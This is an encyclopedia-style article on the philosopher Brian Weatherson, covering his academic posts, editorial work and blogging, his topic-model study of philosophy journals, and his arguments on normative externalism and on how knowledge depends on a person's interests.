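# Brian Weatherson: career and philosophical work

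## Education, university posts, editing and blog

Brian Weatherson is an Australian philosopher who holds the Marshall M. Weinberg chair at the University of Michigan. He works mainly in epistemology (the theory of knowledge and rational belief) and the philosophy of language, and has long been interested in ethics and decision theory (the study of rational choice). He has written about whether ignorance of moral standards excuses wrongdoing, how far knowledge depends on the choice a person faces, whether a single number can capture a degree of confidence, and what people mean when they say something "might" be so.

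His books are *Epistemic Modality* (2011, edited with Andy Egan), *Normative Externalism* (2019), *A History of Philosophy Journals, Volume 1* (2022) and *Knowledge: A Human Interest Story* (2024). He has also written many articles, about sixty of them by early 2018.

### University posts

Weatherson studied at Monash University in Melbourne, where he earned an honours degree and then, in 1998, a PhD with the thesis "On Uncertainty". Weatherson (2018) dates the honours degree to 1994 in his curriculum vitae, but his University of Michigan staff page lists 1991. Some of his early work was close to economics. In 1996 he gave a conference paper on revealed preference, the economists' practice of inferring people's preferences from their choices, and in 2002 he published an article on Keynes, uncertainty and interest rates in the *Cambridge Journal of Economics*.

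He then made his career in the United States. He was a faculty fellow at Syracuse from 1999 to 2001, an assistant professor at Brown from 2001 to 2004, and an associate professor at Cornell from 2004 to 2007 and at Rutgers from 2008 to 2011. He has been at Michigan since 2012. An earlier version of the CV, Weatherson (2013), has the same dates. Some online biographies list him at Brown from 2004, at Cornell from 2008 and at Rutgers from 2011, but his blog posts fit the CV. In July 2003 he was writing about Brown's teaching as a member of the university, and in September 2008 he called Rutgers "my university".

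Alongside his American posts, Weatherson held a quarter-time fellowship at Arché, a philosophy research centre at the University of St Andrews in Scotland. It began in 2008, and he still listed it as current in March 2018. In the preface to his latest book, *Knowledge* (2024), he recalls belonging to that community "for a decade", so the fellowship probably ended in 2018 or soon after. He drafted and tried out many of his papers on knowledge there, and he jokes that the mistakes people in St Andrews talked him out of could fill a book as long as *Knowledge*.

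Weatherson gave his inaugural lecture as Weinberg Professor at Michigan, "Running Risks Morally", in November 2012. He ran the department's graduate studies committee from 2014 to 2016. He spent the first half of 2019 on sabbatical at the Australian National University, where he wrote most of the manuscript of *Knowledge*, and he taught a graduate seminar from the draft in early 2020. The department's website still listed him as Weinberg Professor in April 2026, but its description of his research was out of date and described him as still writing the book he published in 2019.

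He has taught subjects outside his official specialisms. By 2018 he had taught decision theory five times and a course on groups and choices, covering game theory, voting theory and group minds, twice. He had also taught one-off courses on time travel and on "philosophical babies". In a January 2018 interview with the American Philosophical Association (APA), he named only game theory when asked which topic philosophers neglect. He sometimes taught graduate seminars on topics before publishing books about them. He taught one on normative uncertainty in 2014, five years before *Normative Externalism* came out. His interest in that topic goes back to at least 2002, when he reviewed Ted Lockhart's *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* for the journal *Mind*.

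### Editing and encyclopedia entries

Weatherson's first large editorial job was as editor-in-chief of *Philosophy Compass*, a journal of survey articles, from 2006 to 2012. In 2006–07 he also co-edited the *Philosophical Review*, which has its office at Cornell, where he was then teaching. He returned to it as an associate editor in 2013, and the journal's *Editorial Team* page also lists him in that role.

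From 2012 to 2014 he was an associate editor of *Thought*, a new journal for papers of up to 4,500 words in metaphysics, epistemology, logic and nearby fields. When he announced its first issue to blog readers in April 2012, he said the journal would be free to read for two years and then, "unfortunately", open only to subscribers. The income would go to a philosophy institute in Aberdeen.

Weatherson's main editorial role is now at *Philosophers' Imprint*, which Stephen Darwall and J. David Velleman founded. Its refereed papers are free online, and authors are asked for a $25 donation with each submission. The founders hoped that university libraries would one day publish research instead of buying it back from commercial publishers. Weatherson had published there in 2004. The role is the clearest change in his duties since 2018. His CV from March of that year doesn't list it, but by 2022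 his publisher was describing him as the journal's editor. As of June 2026, the journal's *About* page lists him as one of twenty editors and as the journal's contact. His last two books are also free to read online.

He has also written three entries for the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, a free online reference work by specialists. The first, from 2002, covers intrinsic and extrinsic properties, which are roughly how a thing is in itself and how it relates to other things. The second, from 2003, covers the problem of the many. A cloud has no sharp edge, so many slightly different collections of droplets have an equal claim to be the cloud, and it is hard to say why there is only one cloud and not millions. The third, from 2009, covers the American metaphysician David Lewis. All three are closely related to Weatherson's research. He published a paper on intrinsic properties in 2001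 and one on the problem of the many in 2003, and he taught graduate seminars on Lewis in 2006 and 2013.

### Thoughts, Arguments and Rants

Weatherson was among the early philosophy bloggers. The sociologist Kieran Healy (2003) recommended his weblog in *Dealing with Philosophers* on 16 February 2003. Healy said he had been meaning to link to it for a while, so it had already been running for some time. He also praised a companion service, Online Papers in Philosophy, which tracked new work on philosophers' websites. The blog became known as *Thoughts, Arguments and Rants*, or TAR.

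People used TAR to argue about both philosophy and the profession. In a June 2004 exchange about the profession, Weatherson asked what it is acceptable to write about on a philosophy blog. The worry was about using other people's ideas, such as whether a blogger may post an argument that a colleague tried out over a drink the night before, and in what form.

Several bloggers took the question up, among them the logician Richard Zach (2004). In *Blog Rules* he doubted that the medium needed any new rules. When another commenter, Jeremy Aarons, objected that blogging is a form of publishing, Zach replied that posting to an internet newsgroup, giving a talk and filing a dissertation are too, and academics already manage those. He argued that print, like a blog post, lasts longer than a conversation, that a blog's audience was probably no bigger than a newsgroup's, and that the person whose idea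 was discussed could reply. He accepted that bloggers need occasional reminders, above all about posting straight after leaving the bar, when they are likely to be rude and to get the other person's view wrong.

Zach's argument works well for ideas that someone has already presented to an audience, but it is less convincing for the remark over a drink, which the speaker never chose to publish. In June 2007 Weatherson returned to a related case in *Citation Practices*, a post about papers that authors put on their websites under the heading "Please don't quote or cite". A reader who saw an important way to generalise such a paper's argument, or who needed its conclusion as the missing premise of another argument, would be stuck. He advised writers to stop making the request.

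Weatherson attended BloggerCon, a bloggers' conference at Harvard, in October 2003, and sat on a panel about blogging in philosophy at an APA meeting in March 2006. That June his domain name was hijacked, and he had to move his blog, home page and email from weatherson.net to weatherson.org. David Chalmers's list of philosophy blogs, *Philosophical Weblogs*, includes TAR, with a note that the list dates back to the heyday of the mid-2000s and that many of its blogs are now inactive or dead. Weatherson was still publishing on TAR some years after that heyday, when he had moved to Michigan. It is unclear whether he keeps up a regular blog today.

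### Crooked Timber

Healy (2003) announced the group blog *Crooked Timber* on 8 July 2003, naming himself, Chris Bertram, "the Farrells" and Weatherson among its founders. The blog was meant for a wider readership than TAR, and much of it was about politics. In his first post, published the same day, Weatherson passed on an argument by the economist John Quiggin against Robert Nozick, the libertarian philosopher who held that most taxation is unjust. Quiggin argued that Nozick would agree that a king who owned all the land could fairly charge rent to everyone living on it. Some such ruler or group did own the land at some point in history, and modern states can count as having acquired it from them by trade. Taxes are therefore rents, and are just by Nozick's own principles.

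His posts over the following years covered elections, sport, the job market, cloning and Australian slang. Many of the serious ones applied philosophy or probability to the news. In August 2003 he argued that a political blogger was too cautious in refusing to call Howard Dean the clear leader in a New Hampshire poll. Dean led John Kerry 28% to 21% in a sample of 600, with an official margin of error of 4%. The arithmetic supports Weatherson, since the standard error of the gap is a little under three points and Dean's seven-point lead was therefore about two and a half standard errors.

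That November he wrote several posts on cloning. He defended an infertile couple's legal right to clone. He also agreed with Ian Wilmut, who helped clone Dolly the sheep, that the law should permit one use of the technology against mitochondrial disease if it proved safe. Wilmut otherwise opposed reproductive cloning.

A post of July 2007 is closer to his research. The physicist Richard Gott had proposed a "Copernican principle" for predicting how long things last: unless there is something special about the present moment, treat it as a random point in the thing's whole lifespan. The mathematics is short. Let *r* be the fraction of the lifespan that has already gone by, and suppose *r* is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The future then lasts (1 − *r*)/*r* times as long as the past. That ratio lies between *a* and *b* exactly when *r* lies between 1/(*b* + 1) and 1/(*a* + 1),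 so the probability is

1/(*a* + 1) − 1/(*b* + 1).

With *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, the formula gives one half, which means that anything, however little is known about it, has an even chance of lasting longer from now on than it has so far. Weatherson wrote that he tends to be "very hostile" to attempts to get precise probabilities from very little data, and invited anyone who believed the formula to take some bets on it. He expresses the same suspicion of false precision throughout his academic papers on probability.

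In at least one case, it is easy to follow the sequence from Weatherson's blog to print. On 2 July 2004 he posted an objection to Christopher Peacocke's *The Realm of Reason*. He read the third chapter as committing Peacocke to the view that a person could come to justified belief in natural selection by looking very hard at a kitchen table and reflecting on what they were doing. His review of the book appeared in the *Times Literary Supplement* that October. Other links are looser. In July 2003 he picked up a point about the rule that authors should "show, not tell" from Andy Egan's blog, and the next year he published a paper on morality and possibility in fiction. But he and Egan were already working together offline and had presented a joint paper that February, so blogging was at most one of several ways they exchanged ideas.

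Writing from St Andrews in June 2004, Weatherson regretted that most of the new group blogs in philosophy drew their members from one department or one city, since for him the attraction of blogging was that it "helps overcome the tyrannies of distance". Three years later he argued that universities should give academics credit for successful blogs, as service to the community and not necessarily as research. His example was *Language Log*, a blog by linguists that an airline magazine had just recommended to passengers. He thought it had reached the public by explaining the linguists' work clearly, without dumbing it down.

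Joshua Knobe, a leading experimental philosopher, wrote in the *New York Times* that twentieth-century philosophers came to see their field as a technical speciality cut off from the rest of intellectual life. In August 2010 Weatherson replied on *Crooked Timber* that this was "a bit of a stretch". He recalled that when he was a graduate student in the 1990s, philosophers routinely relied on psychological studies of autism and child development, and metaphysicians had been arguing from physics for decades. He posted there less after 2012. In a later contribution to a symposium on Joseph Carens's book about the ethics of immigration, he urged philosophy departments to build courses around the book.

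### A history of philosophy from its journals

In November 2003 Weatherson broke down by specialism the 438 positions in that autumn's *Jobs for Philosophers*, the profession's job listing. In his analysis for 2004–05, he noted an apparent shortage of openings in logic, and Zach responded. He later posted a study of citations on TAR and then on the news site *Daily Nous*. In *Citation Patterns Across Journals*, he hypothesised from what he admitted was a small sample that no philosophy journal is really a generalist one.

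The largest of these projects is *A History of Philosophy Journals, Volume 1* (Weatherson 2022), which he put on GitHub in 2020 and Michigan Publishing Services published two years later. It covers 32,261 English-language research articles from twelve leading journals, from 1876, when *Mind* began, to 2013, the last year for which he could get every issue. In section 1.9, *Strengths and Weaknesses*, he calculates that reading them all at one an hour, forty hours a week, would take sixteen years.

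Weatherson therefore used a computer to sort the articles. The archive JSTOR supplied a list of the words in each article and how often each occurs, leaving out very common words and those of one or two letters. Weatherson ran these lists through a technique called Latent Dirichlet Allocation, which ignores word order and treats each article as a mixture of topics. A topic is a set of probabilities for words. For example, an article on causation is more likely than most to contain "cause" and "counterfactual". The software searches for the topics and mixtures that best fit the word counts, then gives every article a probability of belonging to each topic.

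The method still requires a good deal of human judgement. The researcher has to choose the number of topics, and Weatherson settled on 90 after some experimentation. He also had to work out what each topic was about. As he explains in *2 The Ninety Topics*, the most probable words in a topic form nearly the same bland list every time, while the most distinctive words are extremely rare ones, occasionally including "weatherson". Some topics were mixtures that no philosopher would put together. One was half about set theory and half about "grue", Nelson Goodman's puzzle about which patterns we may project into the future. Increasing the number of topics was as likely to split a good topic as a mixed one, so he labelled this one "Sets and Grue" and divided its articles in a second analysis. He divided ten topics this way in all.

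He then grouped the topics into twelve familiar branches of philosophy and plotted each branch's share by year. Most shares change slowly, because when a topic goes out of fashion, another from the same branch usually replaces it. Philosophy of language is the exception. In the book's *Introduction*, he reports that it was invisible in the journals until a mid-century boom in work influenced by Wittgenstein, and that it routinely made up about 10% of articles afterwards. Idealism, the family of views on which reality is in some way mental, also surprised him. It dominated the journals before the First World War and remained prominent between the wars, while Frege, Moore and Russell, whom later philosophers treat as the major figures of the period, had almost no effect on the journals at the time.

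The method's most serious weakness is that the software processes only strings of letters, so it cannot distinguish a new subject from a new way of writing about an old one. This matters for the finding about language. When philosophers in 1950s Britain took up a plain, everyday vocabulary, the model classed this as a move to new subject matter, although they were mostly discussing the old questions. The rise of philosophy of language is probably not the same kind of error. Weatherson checked what the articles were about and found that many from those years do discuss language. Philosophy of language's share also stayed at about 10% after the Wittgensteinian work declined and philosophers of language moved on to quite different topics, which a passing fashion in prose would not explain.

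The choice of sources is another limit. Logical positivism, which tied meaning to verification, appears in the data mainly in decline, and Weatherson allows that this may be because he looked at journals that publish mostly in English. The blog post *A big-data contribution to the history of philosophy* (2020) contrasts his approach with maps of the subject that trace influence between philosophers. Counting articles includes the many that such maps leave out, but it doesn't measure their importance. Russell's "On Denoting", one of the most famous papers of the century, appeared in *Mind* in 1905 between two long articles on Idealism, and it counts as one article in the yearly totals.

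## Normative externalism in ethics and in belief

In 2014 Weatherson published his inaugural lecture for the Weinberg chair, part of a project that became his book *Normative Externalism* (Weatherson 2019). In the book, he argues that it is important for people to live up to the correct principles, rather than their own, by doing what is actually right and believing what is rational. His opponents, normative internalists, think that what a person believes about these standards, or has good reason to believe about them, affects how that person should act or how others should judge them.

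His main historical example is Robespierre, the architect of the French Revolution's Reign of Terror. Robespierre followed his principles and had people executed on "incredibly flimsy pretexts". If living by one's own principles were what mattered most, he would deserve much credit. Weatherson thinks he deserves none, and that it would have been better if he had been a hypocrite. Field (2020), in *Normative Externalism by Brian Weatherson*, quotes the book's reason for conforming to good principles: "because they are good, not because they are one's own".

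Russell (2020), however, points out in a review also called *Normative Externalism* that by Weatherson's own account Robespierre had ample reason to think he had gone wrong. The example therefore refutes the view that people should follow whatever principles they hold, but not the internalist view that they should follow the principles it is rational for them to hold. Weatherson needs a separate argument against the second view.

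### Carla's syrup and Martha's steak

Weatherson thinks the best case for internalism is what he calls the symmetry argument. According to this argument, people should handle uncertainty about the facts and uncertainty about which moral claims are true in much the same way.

*Running Risks Morally* (Weatherson 2014) presents the symmetry argument through two cases. Carla is baking a cake for a fundraiser. She is fairly sure that an unmarked bottle contains sweetening syrup, but it might contain arsenic. Martha prefers steak to tofu. She has read the biology and the philosophy and concluded that eating meat is permissible, but she isn't certain. In the example, the bottle does contain syrup and eating meat is permissible. Carla would still do something badly wrong if she used the syrup. If the argument is sound, Martha would also do something wrong by ordering the steak.

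Some invented numbers show what hedging would mean for Martha. Suppose she is 90% confident that eating meat is permissible and 10% confident that it is seriously wrong. Let tofu be worth 0 either way. Let steak be worth 1 if it is permissible, since she likes it better, and −100 if it is seriously wrong. Weighting each value by her confidence gives:

- Steak: (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × −100) = −9.1
- Tofu: 0

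So she should have the tofu. With these values, steak would be the better choice only if she were more than 99% confident that eating meat is permissible.

Weatherson accepts this kind of caution for Carla but rejects it for Martha. Carla is unsure whether her guests will be poisoned, whereas Martha knows what happens to the cow and is unsure only how much it matters. The −100 comes from a moral theory that is false in the example, and he thinks a false theory should not affect what she does, however confident she is in it. But if the theory were true, Martha should refuse the steak despite her 90% confidence that eating it was permissible.

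Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, objects that a view like Weatherson's ignores how much is at stake. People wear seatbelts although they don't expect to crash, and it seems just as sensible to give up a slightly tastier meal to avoid a small chance of doing something terrible.

But Makins also describes serious problems for hedging, and Martha's numbers illustrate one of them. If the −100 were −5, steak would score 0.4 and she should order it, but neither moral theory settles how to put their values on one scale. A theory that Martha thinks almost certainly false could also determine her choice if its numbers were large enough. Makins proposes asking how much a person would want each option if a given theory were true, instead of how much value the theory assigns to it. Weatherson doesn't need a remedy, because on his view nobody has to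 do this calculation.

### ProbWrong and the art gallery

An internalist needs a principle to get from Martha's doubt to the conclusion that she shouldn't eat steak. Weatherson calls the simplest one ProbWrong: if one option might be wrong and the other is definitely permissible, it is wrong to choose the first.

He shows that ProbWrong rules out ordinary moral doubt. Suppose Martha is certain of ProbWrong, certain that tofu is permissible and almost certain that steak is too, and suppose she knows all this about herself. ProbWrong implies that steak is wrong for her. She can work this out, so she should be certain that steak is wrong and can't coherently remain almost certain that it is permissible. Her only coherent options are complete certainty that steak is permissible and complete certainty that it isn't. Weatherson finds this absurd, since the ethics of eating meat is hard and it is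 reasonable to be unsure about it.

The argument depends on using "wrong" in the same sense both times. It succeeds against ProbWrong, but few of his opponents hold that principle. Ted Lockhart, whose book Weatherson had reviewed in 2002, holds something closer to the view that the risky choice is irrational. Andrew Sepielli (2016), in *Moral Uncertainty and Fetishistic Motivation*, defends hedging but also rejects ProbWrong. He thinks that what someone should do when unsure depends on how wrong each option might be and on the reasons in its favour, and the probability of wrongness alone captures neither. Weatherson declines to refute the alternatives one at a time, which he compares to a game of Whack-a-Mole. Instead, he attacks the comparison with Carla that makes such principles attractive.

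Weatherson thinks Martha is much more like Bob, who is unsure what makes a life go well. Bob's colleague believes that appreciating beauty is in itself a large part of welfare. Bob thinks this is probably false, and in the example he is right, since welfare consists of health, happiness and friendship. He doesn't enjoy visual art, and he has already learned what he can from it. Stopping at a gallery on his way home would be almost no trouble, and it would greatly improve his life if his colleague were right. He walks home instead, and Weatherson thinks this is perfectly rational.

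Weatherson accepts that it is irrational for Bob to risk the things that actually make up his welfare, such as his health, for no gain. But someone who favours hedging needs a broader claim, which Weatherson rejects, that it is irrational for Bob to risk anything that might, for all he knows, turn out to be part of welfare.

Bob's case is persuasive partly because little is at stake. An internalist could reply that Bob should have gone to the gallery, and that skipping it seems harmless only because we know his colleague is wrong. Weatherson therefore needs to explain what would be wrong with going.

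### Moral fetishism

His explanation is about motives. Bob wouldn't go to the gallery for pleasure or to learn anything, so he could only go because he wanted his life to go well, whatever that involves. Weatherson finds this perverse, since a sensible person wants health and friendship, not "welfare" in the abstract. Likewise, Martha doesn't value the cow's interests above her dinner, and in the example she doesn't have to. If she turns down the steak, it can only be because she wants to do what is right, whatever that is. Weatherson calls this motive moral fetishism, a term he takes from the philosopher Michael Smith. A good person dives into a river because a child is drowning, and doesn't also need to think that rescuing children is right.

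Sepielli replies that Martha could be thinking of the cow. She is partly inclined to believe that its suffering matters, so she can be partly moved by it, just as someone can drive to a shop without being sure it is open. She might say, "If the cow's interests matter, I'd be doing something very wrong", but that could be an honest way of reporting her doubts. Smith's later work supports this reading. He makes the strength of a moral motive depend on how confident the person is, and he doesn't regard motives that come from uncertain judgements as more fetishistic than others.

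Sepielli also denies that a bad motive would show hedging to be a mistake, since a person can do the right thing for a poor reason. He adds that someone who is aware of being unsure has to act somehow, and ignoring the doubt looks no more admirable than responding to it. This seems to me the most damaging reply.

 

Even if hedging involves an unattractive motive, that is a fact about the person who hedges, and Weatherson needs a conclusion about what Martha should do.

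Hicks, in *Moral Hedging and Responding to Reasons*, accepts more of Weatherson's picture, including that an action earns moral credit only when the person responds to the reasons that justify it. But she thinks that obstacles create reasons. If roadworks block the way to the grocery store, a driver has a reason to take a longer route. Moral uncertainty is also an obstacle, because it makes it hard to act rightly except by luck. When Martha can't resolve it, she may have a real, if second-best, reason to choose the safer option, and ignoring that reason can itself be a kind of apathy. Hicks admits that she hasn't fully defended the claim that such reasons exist. An externalist could also answer that Martha should aim to respond to what matters rather than to act permissibly.

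Weatherson makes some large concessions. He allows that people can reasonably avoid an act because it might be cowardly or might take unfair advantage of others, and that someone who thinks killing is wrong because it destroys a soul, and that cows might have souls, acts immorally by eating cows. But he rules out treating wrongness itself as a further reason. He admits that he has no fully satisfying account of people who make sacrifices for the sake of conscience, or of why it is good to stop and think about what is right. He suggests that moral reflection is a way of organising and reconciling the things we already value. Sepielli answers that some moral questions deserve more thought because they are hard and unsettled, even for someone who happens to have the right answer. Weatherson can't easily say this if moral uncertainty never affects what a person should do.

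### An ally with a different argument

The case against hedging doesn't depend on fetishism. Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, reaches a similar conclusion by thinking about blame. If people should act on their moral confidence levels, someone who is certain of a terrible moral view should act on it and isn't to blame for doing so. But Harman thinks that a Mafia member who sincerely believes he must kill innocent people to protect his "family" is plainly to blame, because knowing that he is killing innocent people is enough to make him blameworthy.

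One of Harman's examples is also a good reply to the complaint about stakes. A father has promised to teach his daughter to drive, as he taught her twin brother. After hearing some conservative speeches, he is 10% confident that teaching a woman to drive is a grave wrong, and 90% confident that breaking his promise would be a lesser one. If teaching her might be a grave enough wrong, hedging means refusing. Harman thinks he should teach her anyway, and that his daughter could fairly resent him if he refused. Caution looks much less attractive here than when the risky theory is a humane one about animals.

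Other critics have looked for cases in which normative and descriptive uncertainty can't be separated. Robinson discusses one from Abelard Podgorski in *Is Normative Uncertainty Irrelevant If Your Descriptive Uncertainty Depends on It?*.

An honest angel gives a woman named Heloise a box and tells her that opening it will be very good. She knows that it holds one of two creatures but not which one, because she is torn between two moral theories that disagree about which creature it would be good to release. If she treats the two creatures as equally likely and uses the true theory's values, +1 and −2, opening the box has an expected value of −0.5. She would then leave it shut, which is clearly a mistake. Robinson replies on behalf of externalists that this calculation leaves out an ordinary fact, what the angel told her. Once Heloise counts that, she can open the box without weighing the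 two theories. Robinson argues only that cases like this don't refute externalism, not that moral uncertainty is irrelevant.

### Guidance and blame

In the book, Weatherson poses a dilemma for more careful internalists, who ask people to follow the principles that it is rational for them to hold. He uses the example of Antoine, who concludes that a man threatening to play pranks on 101 people should be killed. Antoine thinks his evidence supports this conclusion, and it fits his other beliefs. If that is enough to make the conclusion rational, careful internalists have to approve of a fanatic, just as cruder internalists do. If rationality instead depends on what the evidence supports, whatever Antoine thinks, they are judging him by an external standard.

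Russell thinks there is a third possibility, asking whether people did the best they could. Antoine probably didn't think hard enough, and Robespierre ignored what was in front of him, so neither can claim that he did. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery. Russell imagines a different Huck, who carefully weighs what his parents, friends and teachers have told him and turns Jim in. This Huck would act wrongly, but Russell thinks he would be blameless because he did the best he could.

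Weatherson's view of blame is much stricter. *Running Risks Morally* compares Hannah, who takes her spouse to a good restaurant that happens to serve bad food, with Hannibal, a 1950s father who saves for his son's education but not his daughter's. Both do harm while believing they are acting well. When they learn of their mistakes, Hannibal should feel guilty and ashamed, but Hannah has no reason to reproach herself. The contrast is convincing, but it doesn't show that moral ignorance never excuses anyone. Russell suggests that externalism may be true of wrongness but false of blame. Weatherson's advice to Martha would still stand in that case, since she is asking what to do.

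Weatherson's position on hypocrisy also hardened. In 2014 he said that someone who is almost sure that eating meat is wrong, and eats it anyway for a tastier lunch, is a hypocrite and shows bad character, even if eating meat is in fact fine. By 2019 he was arguing that hypocrisy isn't a vice.

Russell's other complaint is that externalism gives no guidance. In one of the book's cases, Zania can prevent a hundred pranks by playing one herself, but she doesn't know whether the good result justifies using her victim. Weatherson answers that she should play the prank if the true moral theory favours the best consequences and shouldn't if it forbids using people, but this doesn't help her decide.

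His defence is that internalists end up in the same place. In the 2014 paper he imagines someone with four options. Option A is right, but she thinks it is horrible. She divides her confidence about the other three among moral theories X, Y and Z, where a negative value means that the option is wrong according to that theory:

| Option | X (0.5) | Y (0.1) | Z (0.4) | Chance of being permissible | Expected value |
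|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 0 | −20 | 0.6 | −8 |
| C | 0 | −30 | −10 | 0.5 | −7 |
| D | −1 | −5 | 0 | 0.4 | −1 |

(The paper gives D an expected value of −2, a slip that doesn't affect the argument.) Lockhart's rule is to choose the option most likely to be permissible, which is B. Sepielli's is to choose the one with the highest expected value, which is D. Each rule ranks the other's choice last, so she settles on C. She is now unsure how to handle her uncertainty, and she might also doubt any rule for settling that. At some point a theorist has to hold her to a standard she may not accept. Weatherson thinks it might as well be a standard about what is really valuable.

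This shows that no theory can guide everyone at every level. It doesn't show that all theories are equally unhelpful, and a rule that usually helps may be better than "do the right thing". In *Internalism without cartesianism privilege*, Bradley (2026) makes a related point about norms that depend on a person's state of mind. People can't always tell what state they are in. Someone who is only just cold may not know it, and so can't always follow a rule about what to do when cold. Bradley replies that they may still be able to follow another rule, such as one for people who aren't hot. There may be a rule people can follow in each state, even if there is no single rule they can follow in every state.

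Bradley presents this as an answer to Weatherson, among others, but it answers him only in part. Bradley's internalism is the view that what people ought to do or believe depends on their mental states, and he concentrates on belief. Weatherson's externalism is compatible with the idea that all evidence is mental. Someone could accept everything Bradley says about guidance and still deny that people should live by their own principles.

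### Doubting one's own reasoning

The second half of the book applies the same idea to belief. Its central claim, which Weatherson calls Change Evidentialism, is that someone with a rational attitude to a claim has no obligation to change that attitude unless their evidence for or against the claim changes. The hard cases involve higher-order evidence, evidence about how well a person has handled their evidence.

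Russell concentrates on one of these cases. Milica's reliable friend Danail tells her that he saw a mutual friend at the mall. She believes him, and then learns that she has taken a drug that makes most people very bad at processing testimony. Weatherson thinks she shouldn't become less confident, though most readers will think she should. The drug is no evidence that the friend was somewhere else, and it gives her no reason to think Danail unreliable, so his word is still a good reason to believe him.

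Weatherson argues that his opponents need the principle "judgment screens evidence". Under this principle, once Milica has judged that the friend was at the mall, she must set aside the evidence behind that judgment and consider only how reliable the judgment is. This would explain why the drug matters, but it also leads to a regress. Suppose a fan predicts how many games a team will win, then learns that her predictions are always too low. She raises her number. The new number is also her prediction, so she has to raise it again, and eventually she expects the team to win more games than it plays. She could stop if she could go back to her original evidence, but the principle requires her to ignore it.

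Russell replies that internalists don't have to accept the principle. Finding out that Danail was lying would give Milica a reason to distrust the inputs to her reasoning, while finding out about the drug gives her a reason to distrust its output. She should be less confident in both cases, but she doesn't have to discard her original evidence in either. This is a good answer to the regress argument. It leaves open how much a warning about one's own reasoning should count, but Change Evidentialism has a problem if such a warning should ever count at all, and Weatherson accepts that a single counterexample would refute his view.

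Weatherson accepts some odd results to keep this view. Another character, Aki, has been persuaded by bad arguments that nobody should believe anything on someone else's word. A friend tells her that the Detroit Tigers won last night, and she believes it. Weatherson calls her "a paragon of rationality", although she thinks her belief is irrational. He compares her to Huckleberry Finn, who does the right thing while thinking it is wrong.

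His treatment of disagreement is less extreme. When two people who seem equally well placed to judge a question disagree, he thinks each should ask why the other disagrees, rather than always moving towards the other's view or always standing firm. The best explanation may be that the other person knows something they don't. Russell largely agrees with him on this.

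## How knowledge depends on the choice at hand

In *Knowledge: A Human Interest Story* (2024), Weatherson argues that what people know depends partly on their interests, meaning what they want and which questions they are trying to answer. On this view, being offered a bet can be enough to make someone stop knowing something. The book contains the latest version of a theory he has worked on since 2005.

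The book begins with the puzzle that knowledge makes it sensible to act, yet almost anything a person knows would be unwise to rely on in some choice. Weatherson knows what he had for breakfast, but he wouldn't bet on it at billion-to-one odds. If knowledge required absolute certainty, nobody would know enough to plan a dinner. A fixed standard below certainty doesn't work either. A host's evidence that a guest has no peanut allergy could just meet that standard, and cooking with peanuts would still be reckless. Weatherson's solution is a standard that varies with the inquiry, rising when a mistake would have serious consequences and when checking would be easy.

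### The Red-Blue game

His main argument uses a quiz with very low stakes. The host writes one sentence in red and another in blue. The player picks a colour, then says whether the sentence in that colour is true or false. A right answer wins $50 and a wrong one wins nothing.

The player, Anisa, read in a reliable history book last night that the Battle of Agincourt took place in 1415, which is correct. The red sentence is "Two plus two equals four", and the blue one gives that date for the battle. She says that the blue sentence is true, and wins.

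Weatherson thinks her choice was irrational even though it worked. Suppose her credence, or degree of confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.99 in the blue sentence and 1 in the red one, and that she trusts the rules:

| Play | Chance of being right | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Red-True | 1 | $50.00 |
| Red-False | 0 | $0.00 |
| Blue-True | 0.99 | $49.50 |
| Blue-False | 0.01 | $0.50 |

Blue-True costs her fifty cents on average, and she gets nothing in return for the risk.

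Most epistemologists, on Weatherson's reading, think that Anisa learned the date from her book and that a quiz can't take this knowledge away. He calls their view orthodox. But if knowledge makes it sensible to act, the orthodox view seems to give her bad advice:

1. Anisa knows that the battle was in 1415.
2. She knows the rules of the game.
3. So she knows that Blue-True will win $50.
4. She also knows that no play wins more than $50.
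5. So Blue-True is as good a choice as any.

Sceptics can reject the first step, but they then have to deny most ordinary knowledge. Others can accept the conclusion and say that Blue-True is a perfectly good play. Weatherson says that Anisa knew the date last night but doesn't know it during the game. Orthodox theorists agree with him that she should play red, so they have to say that it can be irrational to do what one knows will turn out best.

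Weatherson admits that all these positions are counterintuitive, including his own, so a view can't be refuted just because it seems odd. He has no clear intuition about whether Anisa knows the date during the game. His evidence is that she should play red, and he argues that the best explanation is that she loses this knowledge.

### Can the standards for action shift alone?

Weatherson spends the most effort answering the orthodox reply, that the game changes what Anisa needs to act but not what she knows. One of his arguments is about Chamari, who gets a much worse offer. If she accepts and the battle was in 1415, a baby somewhere gets one second of pure joy. If it wasn't, all of humanity suffers for eternity. She sensibly declines. Orthodox theorists think she still knows the date, so she should be able to state it. But to explain why she declined, she has to add that the battle might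 have been in some other year. She would then be saying that it was fought in 1415 but might not have been, which sounds incoherent.

An orthodox theorist could reply that the offer also raises the standard for asserting things. But then knowing something wouldn't be enough for either acting on it or saying it, and Weatherson finds it hard to see what the point of knowledge would be.

The orthodox theorist also has to explain why red is better than blue. One idea is that Anisa should rely only on something stronger than knowledge, such as certainty. But she isn't certain of the rules either, since she may have misheard them and game shows sometimes fail to pay. If she could rely only on certainties, she couldn't rely on either Red-True or Blue-True to win $50.

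Probability does better here, because doubts about the rules affect both colours equally. If there is a 5% chance that the show won't pay, Red-True is worth $47.50 and Blue-True about $47.03. Weatherson replies by changing the blue sentence to "Thirteen times seventeen is two hundred and twenty-one". Standard probability theory gives every truth of arithmetic a probability of 1, so the two plays have the same expected payoff, but he thinks Anisa should still play red. This reply is weaker than it looks, because real people aren't certain of their multiplication, and a theorist could model that by giving the sentence a credence below 1.

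His example of Parveen is harder to answer. She glimpses her old friend Rahul across a restaurant, although she thought he was living in Italy. Normally, his being there would be part of her evidence, a fact she could use in deciding whether to greet him. Suppose she then plays the game, and the blue sentence is "Rahul is in this restaurant". She should play red. But if his presence is part of her evidence, its probability given that evidence is 1, and red has no advantage. An orthodox theorist has to say that Rahul's presence was never part of her evidence, and the same reasoning would rule out most of what people ordinarily treat as evidence.

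Someone could accept this and say that Parveen only ever had the experience of seeming to see Rahul. Weatherson thinks that leads back to Descartes's problem of how to get from facts about one's own mind to knowledge of the outside world, and he doesn't believe anyone has solved it.

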